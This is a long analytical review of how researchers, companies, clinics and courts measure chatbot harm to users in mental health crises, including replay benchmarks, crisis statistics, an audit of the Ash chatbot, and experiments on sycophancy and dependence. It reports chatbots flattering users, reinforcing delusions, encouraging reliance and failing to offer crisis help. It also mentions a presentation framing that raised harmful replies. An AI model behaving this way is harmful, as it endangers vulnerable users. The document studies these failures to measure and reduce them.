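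Real messages differ in how readily they draw a delusional reply, and those that do so most readily would do so again. The example therefore shows that selection can create a gap of this size, but not how much of the actual gap it explains. Moore and colleagues suggest that the gap may also arise partly because the replay lacked parts of the original product, including hidden instructions and memory of earlier conversations. The version of GPT-4o may matter too, since the replay used one from November 2024 and *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports that later updates made the model more sycophantic.

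Moore and colleagues conclude that replay may underestimate how often these behaviours occur in some real products, but the missing parts could also make it overestimate them. Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o more harmful through the developer interface than in the app, so replaying through that interface could make a model look worse. Replaying randomly chosen windows from the same logs would help settle this, because selection could not explain a gap between the replayed and original responses.

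Until someone does that, the fairest baseline for a new model is GPT-4o's replayed score. GPT-5.4 reduced delusional content by 70.6 percentage points compared with the transcripts and by 34.7 points compared with the replayed GPT-4o, which is still a large reduction. Selection has the opposite effect on the results for discouraging harm. The team chose windows in which the original chatbot had discouraged harm, so it looks more protective than it usually was.

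### Replaying ordinary conversations

OpenAI avoids this kind of selection by replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations before it releases a model. Its study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The new model rewrites one reply in each sampled conversation, and OpenAI compares the results with the model's behaviour after release.

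For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 5.5 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000, and the rate after release was 3.7. On prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models failed on them, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies 1.3 percent of the time, about 350 times the rate in real use. *DelusionEval* is closer to the second test. Its percentages measure how models respond in conversations already known to be difficult, and reveal almost nothing about how often failures occur in real use.

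When the study tested the sources of its forecasting errors, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the real product. Replaying conversations with an older model mattered less. This is a reason to take the missing instructions and memory in *DelusionEval* seriously. But the older and newer models in OpenAI's study all belonged to the GPT-5 series, so their earlier replies were probably more alike than those of GPT-4o and Grok. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method also cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

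### Adding more of the conversation

Delusional spirals can run to hundreds or thousands of messages, so a 20-message window leaves out most of what came before. To test the effect, Moore and colleagues added up to 400 earlier messages to the windows and replayed them to GPT-5.4. The model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of tests with no added messages and in 41.1 percent with 350 added.

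The two figures cover different sets of windows. Only windows from late in long conversations have 350 preceding messages, so the team left out the others at that length. Some of the increase may therefore come from late windows being harder. The team repeated its analysis with a constant set of windows for delusional content and for discouraging violence, but reports no such check for self-harm.

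The formula counts the reply to every user message in a window, and some of those messages may not have called for a response about self-harm. The 30.0 percent figure therefore also does not mean that GPT-5.4 ignored three in ten suicidal messages.

A longer history also tends to contain more bad replies for the model to imitate. To separate the two effects, the team fitted a regression for each group of behaviours:

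probability of the behaviour = α + β₁ × (added messages / 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies showing it / 0.1) + error

The coefficient β₁ estimates the effect of 100 more messages when the share of earlier replies showing the behaviour stays the same. For GPT-5.4, delusional content rose by about 4 percentage points and attachment to the user by about 6, while discouraging harm fell by about 4. Sycophancy and facilitating harm showed no clear change. Conversation length therefore seems to have an effect of its own, at least for this model.

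Other models became safer as the conversation history grew. Nicholls and colleagues had a researcher play a user who gradually came to believe that the world was a simulation, in a conversation with GPT-5. They then sent five models the same test messages after none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116. GPT-4o's risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant challenged the delusion and urged the user to get help more strongly when they had the full history.

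This may be because a long history gives a cautious model more evidence that something is wrong. The study used one invented conversation and usually one reply per test message, so it cannot show how common this pattern is. It does show that a short test can rank models misleadingly, because extra context may help one model and harm another.

### The user was answering another model

When a conversation is replayed, the new model receives an older model's replies as if it had written them itself. Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) calls this prefilling and compares it to steering a ship that is already moving. Anthropic used conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm that users had shared through its feedback button. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91 percent of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 73 percent and Opus 4.1 in 36 percent. The company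 notes that this measures whether a model can recover from an older model's mistakes, not how it would behave from the start.

These results also allow a rare comparison between replayed and constructed conversations. In Anthropic's separate multi-turn test scenarios about suicide and self-harm, the three models ranked in the same order as in the replayed conversations, scoring 86, 78 and 56 percent. For sycophancy, the two methods gave different results. Opus 4.5 did very well when another model played the user but corrected course in only 10 percent of replayed conversations, compared with 37 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks Haiku 4.5 did better on the replayed conversations because it had trained that model to push back more.

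A model can also pick up the style of the replies in a fixed history. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models use software tools, warns that a history of correct replies can inflate scores because the model learns from them. In *DelusionEval* the history often contains harmful replies, so the same effect could make a model look worse than it would if the history contained its own replies.

The user's later messages are a more serious problem, because they respond to what the original chatbot said. Suppose the original chatbot praised a user's plan to give up work for a cosmic mission, and the user thanked it. A new model might instead ask how the user has been sleeping. The user might then have answered honestly, become angry or closed the app, but the transcript used for the next test still contains the original praise and thanks. For this reason, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which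 replays conversations to study how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, limits its conclusions to "the user messages already observed".

*TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark that simulates users, found that testing one model on another's recorded conversation changed scores substantially in both directions. It concludes that the results depend on which model produced the recording. Researchers therefore cannot correct for replay by assuming that it always makes scores too high or always too low.

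In the logs, Mehta and colleagues found that delusional messages from the chatbot helped to predict later delusional messages from the user, even after accounting for what the user had already written. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence on whether it continued the delusion. Replay removes both effects for the new model, because its replies never reach the user or become part of its own history. Replay therefore can't show whether a safer reply would have changed the rest of the conversation.

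### The privacy cost of longer excerpts

Moore and colleagues released only the short windows, so outside researchers can repeat the main test but not the analysis of longer conversations, where GPT-5.4 did worse. Repeating the main test also takes some care, because Stanford University's released dataset has 725 windows and 18 behaviours, compared with 677 pairings of window and behaviour and 16 behaviours in the paper.

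The 20-message limit only partly protects people's privacy. The windows can overlap, and one participant contributed 99 of them, so someone with access to the data might be able to piece together longer stretches of a conversation. The paper also prints short excerpts from users' messages.

De-identification may also affect the results. The invented names are full names, sometimes with professional titles, and look out of place in an intimate chat. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a model could detect from this that it is being tested.

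Withholding the longer histories was the right decision, since a few hundred messages about someone's family, work and beliefs can identify them without a name. Stanford could let outside researchers run approved tests on its computers without copying the text, as some providers of health data do. This would work for models that researchers can download, but testing a model that runs only on a company's servers would require sending the company the private conversations.

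## Records held by companies, clinics and courts

Chatbot companies already hold the private conversations that outside researchers struggle to obtain. They store chats whether or not anyone complains, so they can look for failures without waiting for volunteers. But a company rarely learns what happened to a user after the last message. Doctors at a psychiatric clinic know that a patient became manic or attempted suicide, but they have seldom read the patient's chats. Court files sometimes contain both the chats and the outcome, for a small number of cases that ended very badly.

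Studies of such records are retrospective, meaning they analyse events that have already happened. They can be better than simulations for estimating how often those events happen, provided the records cover the right people and whoever searches them can recognise a crisis.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI did not always look for people in distress. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts a period when the company's investigators searched chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. In October 2025 the company published estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

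| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Suicide | 0.15 percent (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05 percent (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 0.03 percent |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer calculated that 0.07 percent was about 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The yearly total also can't be calculated from the weekly figures. If the same people return in crisis every week, the yearly share is close to the weekly one, but if different people appear each week, it could be many times larger.

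These figures count users in distress, not failures by the chatbot, for which OpenAI mostly reports relative changes. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standard on suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, which could mean a fall from 20 percent to 7 or from 2 percent to 0.7. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the updated GPT-5 scored 91 percent and the previous version 77 percent, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The real-world rate in OpenAI's replay study does not show how often the chatbot fails in conversations about self-harm, because it is a share of all traffic, most of which is unrelated to self-harm.

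OpenAI's 2026 updates follow the same pattern. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, puts weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no new estimate of how many are in crisis. Later in the year, OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39 percent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. It also tested summaries that give the model safety-related context from a user's earlier conversations. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more for someone in crisis, because a mistake in the summary could affect how the model treats that person in later conversations.

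Anthropic has published less about crises. It runs a classifier, a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with crisis resources, but its account of the system does not include the number of users who trigger the banner. Counting banners would overstate the number of people in crisis, because the classifier also flags fiction about suicide.

Anthropic has studied a wider range of real conversations. In 2025 it used Clio, an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, to study emotional conversations, which it put at 2.9 percent of Claude use. Claude resisted the user's requests in fewer than 10 percent of coaching and counselling chats, and users' language typically became more positive as they talked. Anthropic takes this shift as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. That is a reasonable reading for someone who arrives feeling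 low, but a person becoming manic may also sound happier with every message. A second study, from January 2026, found a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations. The closeness of this rate to OpenAI's 0.07 percent means little, because OpenAI's figure is a share of weekly users rather than conversations, and a distorted sense of reality covers much more than psychosis.

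### How far to trust the counts

Nobody can read the chats of hundreds of millions of people, so the companies rely on classifiers, and a classifier's mistakes matter most when the thing it looks for is rare. The share of users it flags is:

flagged share = (share of real cases caught × true share) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true share))

Suppose a classifier flags 0.15 percent of users. If it catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, about 0.06 percent of users are in crisis, and most of the people it flags are not. If it catches only half of real cases but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, about 0.28 percent are in crisis. The same published number could therefore describe populations whose crisis rates differ more than fourfold.

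OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly, and that it tolerates some false positives to find enough real cases. In its announcement, it gives neither the false-positive nor the false-negative rate and does not explain whether the estimates correct for these errors. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, the estimates are good evidence that there are at least hundreds of thousands of crises on ChatGPT each week. They are not reliable enough to show whether the share is rising or falling.

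The human checks that OpenAI does describe assess the quality of replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If chance would produce agreement half the time, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, similar to the moderate agreement other teams have found among clinicians.

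Outsiders cannot inspect the classifiers, but they can open accounts, type messages about suicide and see whether they trigger a safeguard. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran such tests for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026). Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no parental alerts. OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to activate, so most of the tests had probably ended before alerts were possible. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

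OpenAI's explanation may cover some of the accounts that produced no alert, but not those linked long enough. The test cannot show whether the classifier missed the messages or detected them but no alert was sent. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the classifier's scores for the test accounts.

### The audit of Ash

The most detailed public check of a company's safeguards on real conversations examined Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December.

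Ash has two safeguards. The conversational model can direct a user to a crisis line. Separately, a classifier screens the user's messages, and a slower language model confirms or rejects each flag. When the system confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

All the users had opted in to sharing their data for research. The IRB at New York University's medical school ruled the study exempt under a Common Rule provision that covers existing information recorded by investigators without identifying anyone. That provision does not require consent, so Slingshot's opt-in goes beyond what the rule requires.

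An LLM judge read each conversation four times and decided whether it showed suicidal ideation or NSSI. In the September batch, two psychologists reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements. Sending them everything flagged even once produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so for the December batch the team sent only conversations flagged in at least three of the four readings.

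The clinicians confirmed three failures, all involving NSSI, in which neither Ash nor the banner offered crisis resources. They found none involving suicide. The team reports a failure rate of 0.38 percent among the approximately 800 conversations the judge had flagged.

This check could not find a risky conversation that both the judge and the classifier had missed, so the August 2026 version of the paper adds a second check. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from all 20,000, without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six contained real risk, and the clinicians found no failures.

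Zero failures in a sample does not mean a rate of zero. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the sample size, which for 600 conversations is 0.5 percent. Stamatis and colleagues report this limit and describe it correctly as applying to all conversations. But 594 of the 600 contained no risk, and Ash could not fail to offer crisis resources to someone who didn't need them. Anyone who wants to know how Ash treats people in danger has only six conversations to go on. When a sample of *n* contains no failures, the upper end of the exact two-sided 95 percent interval is:

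upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

For six conversations, the two-sided limit is about 46 percent, and the one-sided limit, which the rule of three approximates, is 39 percent. A system that failed one in three people at risk would have about a 9 percent chance of handling six in a row correctly. The random sample is therefore consistent both with Ash being very reliable and with it missing a large minority of people at risk.

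The sample also helps interpret the three known failures. Six of the 600 sampled conversations (1 percent) contained real risk, which suggests that about 200 of the full 20,000 did, with a plausible range of roughly 75 to 430. Many of the 800 that the judge flagged were therefore probably false alarms.

| Conversations counted | Failures found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 3 | 0.015 percent |
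| About 800 that the judge flagged | 3 | 0.38 percent |
| About 200 estimated to contain real risk | 3 | about 1.5 percent |
| 600 drawn at random | 0 | up to 0.5 percent |
| 6 of those 600 with real risk | 0 | up to 46 percent |

The estimate of 1.5 percent is reassuringly low and is the closest to what a worried user or parent would want to know, but it includes only failures that the judge helped to find, so the true rate could be higher. To show with the same method that Ash fails fewer than 5 percent of people at risk, clinicians would need to find no failures in about 60 risky conversations. At this prevalence, they would have to read about 6,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many.

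The judge's instructions may also have made it miss cases. They describe false positives as deeply harmful, rule out flagging urges to self-harm that a user is resisting with coping strategies, and treat an explicit denial of intent as strongly protective. These are defensible clinical judgements, but they narrow what counts as risk. The instructions also state that the detection system did not flag the session under review, although an earlier line says that it may or may not have done so. Being told that another system did not flag a session may make the judge less likely to flag it.

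A conversation passed if the banner with crisis resources appeared, even if Ash's own reply was clumsy or worse. The audit also left out conversations with fewer than three messages, which could include those of people who typed one desperate line and closed the app. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that users who share their data may differ from others in how distressed or trusting they are.

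Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it. These ties do not make the figures wrong, and the paper openly states its limits. The company's own staff added the check that showed how little the random sample can reveal about people at risk. But Slingshot keeps the conversations private to protect its users, so outsiders cannot reread the ones that passed.

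### Why Ash's test scores differ from its record

Stamatis and colleagues also put Ash through four published safety tests, and it failed far more often in them than in real use. In one test, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, the model received each of ten prompts about suicide and self-harm 100 times. Ash gave a harmful reply 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5 and 29 percent for GPT-5.2. When the user added that the request was for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 10 percent, close to the rates for Gemini 3 Flash (10.5 percent) and GPT-5 (13 percent).

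Another test used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. Ash answered 11.3 percent of them directly, and GPT-5.2 answered 60.2 percent. The first version of the paper counted this as evidence that Ash produces less enabling or harmful content, but the later version says that directness is not in itself a measure of safety. The later reading is better supported, because Ash directly answered a question about the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts only 25 percent of the time, while GPT-5 did so 93 percent of the time.

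The safety tests and the audit differ in almost every respect, so the gap between their results doesn't show that the tests exaggerate the danger. The test prompts include requests for harmful information, which most users never make. The tests ran the conversational model without the classifier or the banner. A reply failed the Center's test if it was harmful and failed the audit if it didn't offer help, so a reply that gave harmful details and then a hotline number would fail the test but pass the audit. Either scoring the 20,000 real conversations for harmful content or running the tests on the complete product would allow a fair comparison.

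### What clinical records show

Doctors' notes can show what happened to a person after the conversation. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in one region for mentions of AI chatbots and read the matches. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, for example by reinforcing delusions. The notes also described patients who had used chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their illness. One of the researchers, Østergaard, also wrote the case report about the student with mania.

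The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the 54,000, but this is not a rate of harm. Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot. The count includes only patients who mentioned their chatbot use to a clinician who then wrote it down, so the real number affected is probably higher. But "might have had harmful consequences" is a judgement made from a few lines in a file, and some of the 38 would have become ill without a chatbot. Repeating the search each year would not reveal a trend, because clinicians who have read about chatbot delusions in the news are more likely to ask about them.

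Danish law allows researchers to use health records with official approval and without each patient's consent. This removes the selection bias that comes with volunteering, but the patients never decided whether to take part.

Some people tell a chatbot things they hide from their clinicians. Laura Reiley's daughter told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her family found the ChatGPT log after her suicide. A search of her therapist's notes for mentions of chatbots might have found nothing. Clinics could reduce this problem by asking every new patient about chatbot use, as they do about alcohol, though some patients would still not answer honestly.

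Case reports contain more detail, because a doctor can reconstruct one patient's history and sometimes read the chats. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis, so the logs cannot establish how much the chatbot contributed.

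Doctors often have no log of the patient's conversation. Eichenberger and colleagues (2025) reported on a man who became psychotic after accidentally poisoning himself with a substitute for table salt, which he had chosen after consulting ChatGPT. They could not obtain his conversation, so they asked the chatbot a similar question. It may not have given them the same answer he received.

Journals also tend to publish unusual cases, so a patient whose chatbot persuaded them to go to hospital is less likely to appear in a case report than one whose chatbot agreed that they were a prophet. Case reports can show that something can happen and suggest what larger studies should measure, but a growing number of them is not evidence that it happens often.

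### Public collections of conversations

A few large sets of real conversations are open to any researcher. WildChat contains about a million, which the Allen Institute for AI collected in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to let it publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million from a website where visitors could try and compare models. Both sets include conversations whether or not they went wrong, so they could serve as a comparison group for the logs of harmed users. A researcher could apply Moore and colleagues' codes to WildChat to measure how often a chatbot of that period claimed to be sentient in ordinary use.

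Public collections of chats such as WildChat are much less useful for studying crises. People who have just agreed to have their conversations published are unlikely to type what they would hide from a therapist. If suicidal messages were as common in WildChat as OpenAI estimates they are on ChatGPT, its roughly 2.5 million exchanges would include just over a thousand such messages. But the public version leaves out conversations that automatic filters marked as toxic, and OpenAI's filter checks for self-harm. Researchers must apply for the full version. The collections also lack any follow-up with users, and the models in them are now several generations old.

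### Transcripts in lawsuits

Lawsuits have made public some of the most detailed records of chatbot use before a suicide. They can also reveal company data that users cannot download. The parents of the 16-year-old in California cited data from OpenAI's moderation system, which their complaint says flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. If that is right, the system did not fail mainly at detection, and a study of the transcript alone could not have shown this.

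A complaint presents one side, however, and the family's lawyers choose which messages to quote. OpenAI replied that the quoted passages lacked context and that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts can be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a hotline and still give dangerous replies in between. Someone with the full transcripts could work out the order of these replies, but OpenAI filed them under seal. In a February 2026 update, the company said that first filings often omit relevant circumstances. OpenAI has an interest in that view, but it is true of any complaint or defence.

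More records may emerge through lawsuits. The same update reports that a California court has coordinated several mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding and that lawyers plan to add more. Lawyers can demand internal documents, including records of which model a person was using and what the company knew. Much of this may stay confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence is tested at trial. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits brought by families.

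Court cases are an even less representative sample than volunteers' logs. A family sues only after something terrible has happened, and only if it finds the log and a lawyer willing to take the case. Courts also decide whether a company is legally responsible for one person's death, and they can do that without estimating how many other users received the same replies and were not harmed.

### Who can see company data

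Even inside the companies, few people look at these conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. OpenAI explains in *Helping people when they need it most* that it sends the chats of users who appear to be planning to harm others to a small team of human reviewers. Anthropic has procedures for assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when a user or third party reports a concern. These documents do not give the number of cases the companies handle.

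Outsiders mostly depend on an invitation, as Transluce did, but governments and courts can compel companies to disclose more. In June 2026 several US states served OpenAI with a subpoena about user safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations over its privacy objections. The order shows that a company can transfer chats on that scale, but the recipients may use them only for the lawsuit.

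California has gone furthest towards routine reporting on suicide risk. Its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicidal ideation or actions with users. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office will publish the data.

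The count of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users at risk. The first refers 9,000 of them but also sends 20,000 referrals to people who were joking or writing fiction, so it reports 29,000. The second reports 3,000 referrals, each for a different user at risk. Readers could not tell from these totals that the first company missed 1,000 people at risk and the second missed 7,000, or that most of the first company's referrals were mistakes. A more useful report would include the number of active users and the results of a clinician's review of randomly chosen conversations, like the one for Ash but larger.

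### Secure access and incident reports

OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing NHS records, is one example of secure access. A researcher writes an analysis using dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and the researcher receives only summary results. A chatbot company could similarly run a researcher's instructions for an LLM judge on its users' conversations and return only counts. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks that include harm to mental well-being. Whether a chatbot falls under that rule depends on how regulators classify it.

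The privacy objection to such access is serious because removing names does not make a long conversation anonymous. Users who learn that strangers may study their chats might also stop confiding in the chatbot, which could deprive some of them of their only support. Returning counts instead of text avoids most of these problems, but nobody can measure an automated judge's false negatives without reading some of the conversations it did not flag. A reasonable compromise would be for clinicians bound by confidentiality to read, on the company's premises, a few thousand conversations from users who had opted in. Whether accepting the terms of service could count as opting in is a separate question.

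Companies have commercial objections too. Saltz and Leibowicz found that legal sensitivities and competition limit what AI labs share even with one another. A company that discloses its failure rate gives plaintiffs evidence that a rival can avoid producing by never measuring its own. Publishing exactly how a classifier works could also help people evade it. These are reasons to require the same measurements from every company and to keep some technical details confidential, but not to withhold the results.

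Adverse-event reporting would require less. Makers of medical devices in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. General-purpose chatbots are not sold as medical devices, so their makers have no such duty. A similar system for chatbots could accept reports from clinicians and families as well as companies. The fear of lawsuits and penalties could be partly addressed as it is in aviation. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

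Such a system could reveal a new kind of failure sooner than a lawsuit would, but not how common it was. The FDA cautions that its own device reports cannot be used to calculate rates, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how many people used the device without trouble. Companies also cannot report deaths they never hear about. Finding those deaths would require linking users' accounts to death records. Companies would then need to know exactly who their users are, but many people talk to a chatbot about suicide because they believe nobody will connect the conversation to them.

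## Experiments with volunteers who are not in crisis

Researchers cannot determine from logs and company records how a chatbot's replies affect users in crisis. They would have to assign replies at random, and ethics boards would not allow that with someone in danger if one of the replies seemed likely to do harm. With volunteers who are well, researchers can randomise how a chatbot responds to mild sadness induced in a laboratory or to an ordinary problem in the volunteer's own life. They can also ask people to judge written crisis conversations about someone else.

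### Making people sad for a few minutes

A film clip is one of the most standardised forms of mood induction. In *Heart Rate Variability, Autonomic Reactivity, and Emotion Regulation during Sadness Induction*, participants settled in for five minutes, looked at a blank screen for another five and rated their mood. They then watched a silent two- to three-minute clip from one of two sad films, rated their mood again and rested for five minutes. Each clip made its viewers significantly sadder.

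*How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019) combined 45 studies that used film clips to change people's mood, with 6,675 participants in total. It measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Mood was 1.49 standard deviations more unpleasant after negative clips than after neutral ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who has just watched a negative clip feels worse than about 93 percent of people who have watched a neutral one. This is a very large effect for psychology, but only relative to ordinary variation in mood, and the unpleasant moods the clips produced do not resemble a suicidal crisis.

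Induced sadness usually fades within minutes. This protects participants but leaves little time for a conversation with a chatbot. The quick recovery can also make a chatbot appear to comfort people who were about to feel better anyway.

Asking people to recall a bad experience comes closer to what they bring to a chatbot, but Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues warn that it can bring back trauma. Researchers who want stress instead of sadness often use the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview in front of two unresponsive judges. In *Cognitive appraisal modulates Theta Burst Stimulation effects on stress-reactive rumination and affect*, participants also counted backwards from 2081 in steps of 13, starting again after every mistake.

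Afterwards, researchers debrief participants by explaining what the study did and why. In *The cardiac autonomic response to acute psychological stress in type 2 diabetes*, participants rested for an hour before the debriefing. Some studies add an exercise to restore participants' mood.

### A chatbot for an induced low mood

*How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) paired mood induction with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Adults in Guangzhou, China, described a recent everyday event that had left them disappointed, worried or excluded. They could not describe severe trauma, bereavement, self-harm or abuse, and people who reported an acute psychological crisis saw support information instead of taking part.

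Wang randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the chatbot for a conversation of three turns each. One version helped them name the feeling, see the event differently and choose a way to cope. The other gave repeated reassurance, emphasised that it was always available and encouraged them to come back. After a three-minute filler task, participants read about a new setback and dealt with it without the chatbot. The session ended with a debriefing and an exercise to restore their mood.

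Among the 380 people in the analysis, negative feelings fell by about the same amount with both versions. A study that measured only this change would have found no difference between them. But people who had received reassurance felt more strongly that they needed the AI for similar relief, by 1.01 points on a seven-point scale. Those who had received help with coping recovered 0.28 points more from the second setback. Raters who didn't know which version people had used also scored their written coping plans slightly higher, by 0.35 out of 12 points.

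Every group in Wang's study used a chatbot, so the shared improvement does not show that either version helped. The differences between the versions are better evidence, though some of the survey questions closely match the chatbot's instructions. For example, the reassuring version encouraged people to return, and the survey asked whether they expected to rely on it. Recovery without the chatbot is the more convincing result because neither version had discussed the second setback.

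*From Dyads to Groups* (2026) uses a similar method for anger and fear. Each participant recalls a personal issue that caused one of the emotions, discusses it with AI, does a filler task, and then repeats the procedure for the other emotion. This lets researchers compare the two emotions in the same person, provided the first has faded by the end of the filler task.

### Flattering replies to a real conflict

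Researchers can ask volunteers to discuss a problem they already have rather than make them sad. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 US participants each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Cheng and colleagues explain in the 2025 preprint that they focused on relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress.

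Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75). Yet they rated the chatbot's replies as better and were more likely to want to use it again.

Two further experiments asked 1,605 people to imagine being in a conflict they read about. The effects were larger than in the live chat, and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 1.34 and 1.04 points. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to these judgements. The smaller effect in the live chat suggests that people hold firmer views about their own conflicts than about invented ones, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

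Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Their results therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more conciliatory. The main outcomes also measured only what participants said they intended to do. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50 percent after flattering ones. The letters were written for the study, however, and do not show whether anyone apologised in real life.

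*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) partly fills this gap with a study of 1,400 US adults in four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, and the fourth had none. It found that sycophantic AI made dealing with people feel harder and less rewarding over time.

Comparisons with the group that had no chatbot are somewhat less reliable. About 16 percent of people in the chatbot groups did not finish all their sessions, while 10 percent of the group without a chatbot did not complete both surveys. The study found no significant difference in dropout, but the published statistics match a test of three groups, which suggests that the test left out the group without a chatbot. If people who disliked the conversations were more likely to leave, those who stayed would no longer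 be comparable with people who had no conversations.

### Chatbot use and loneliness

Longer trials show whether an effect builds up, which matters for people who return to a chatbot every night. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

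Fang and colleagues reported some effects of these assignments in the first version of their paper, released in March 2025, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects. In every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot beyond the daily task, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show what happens without one.

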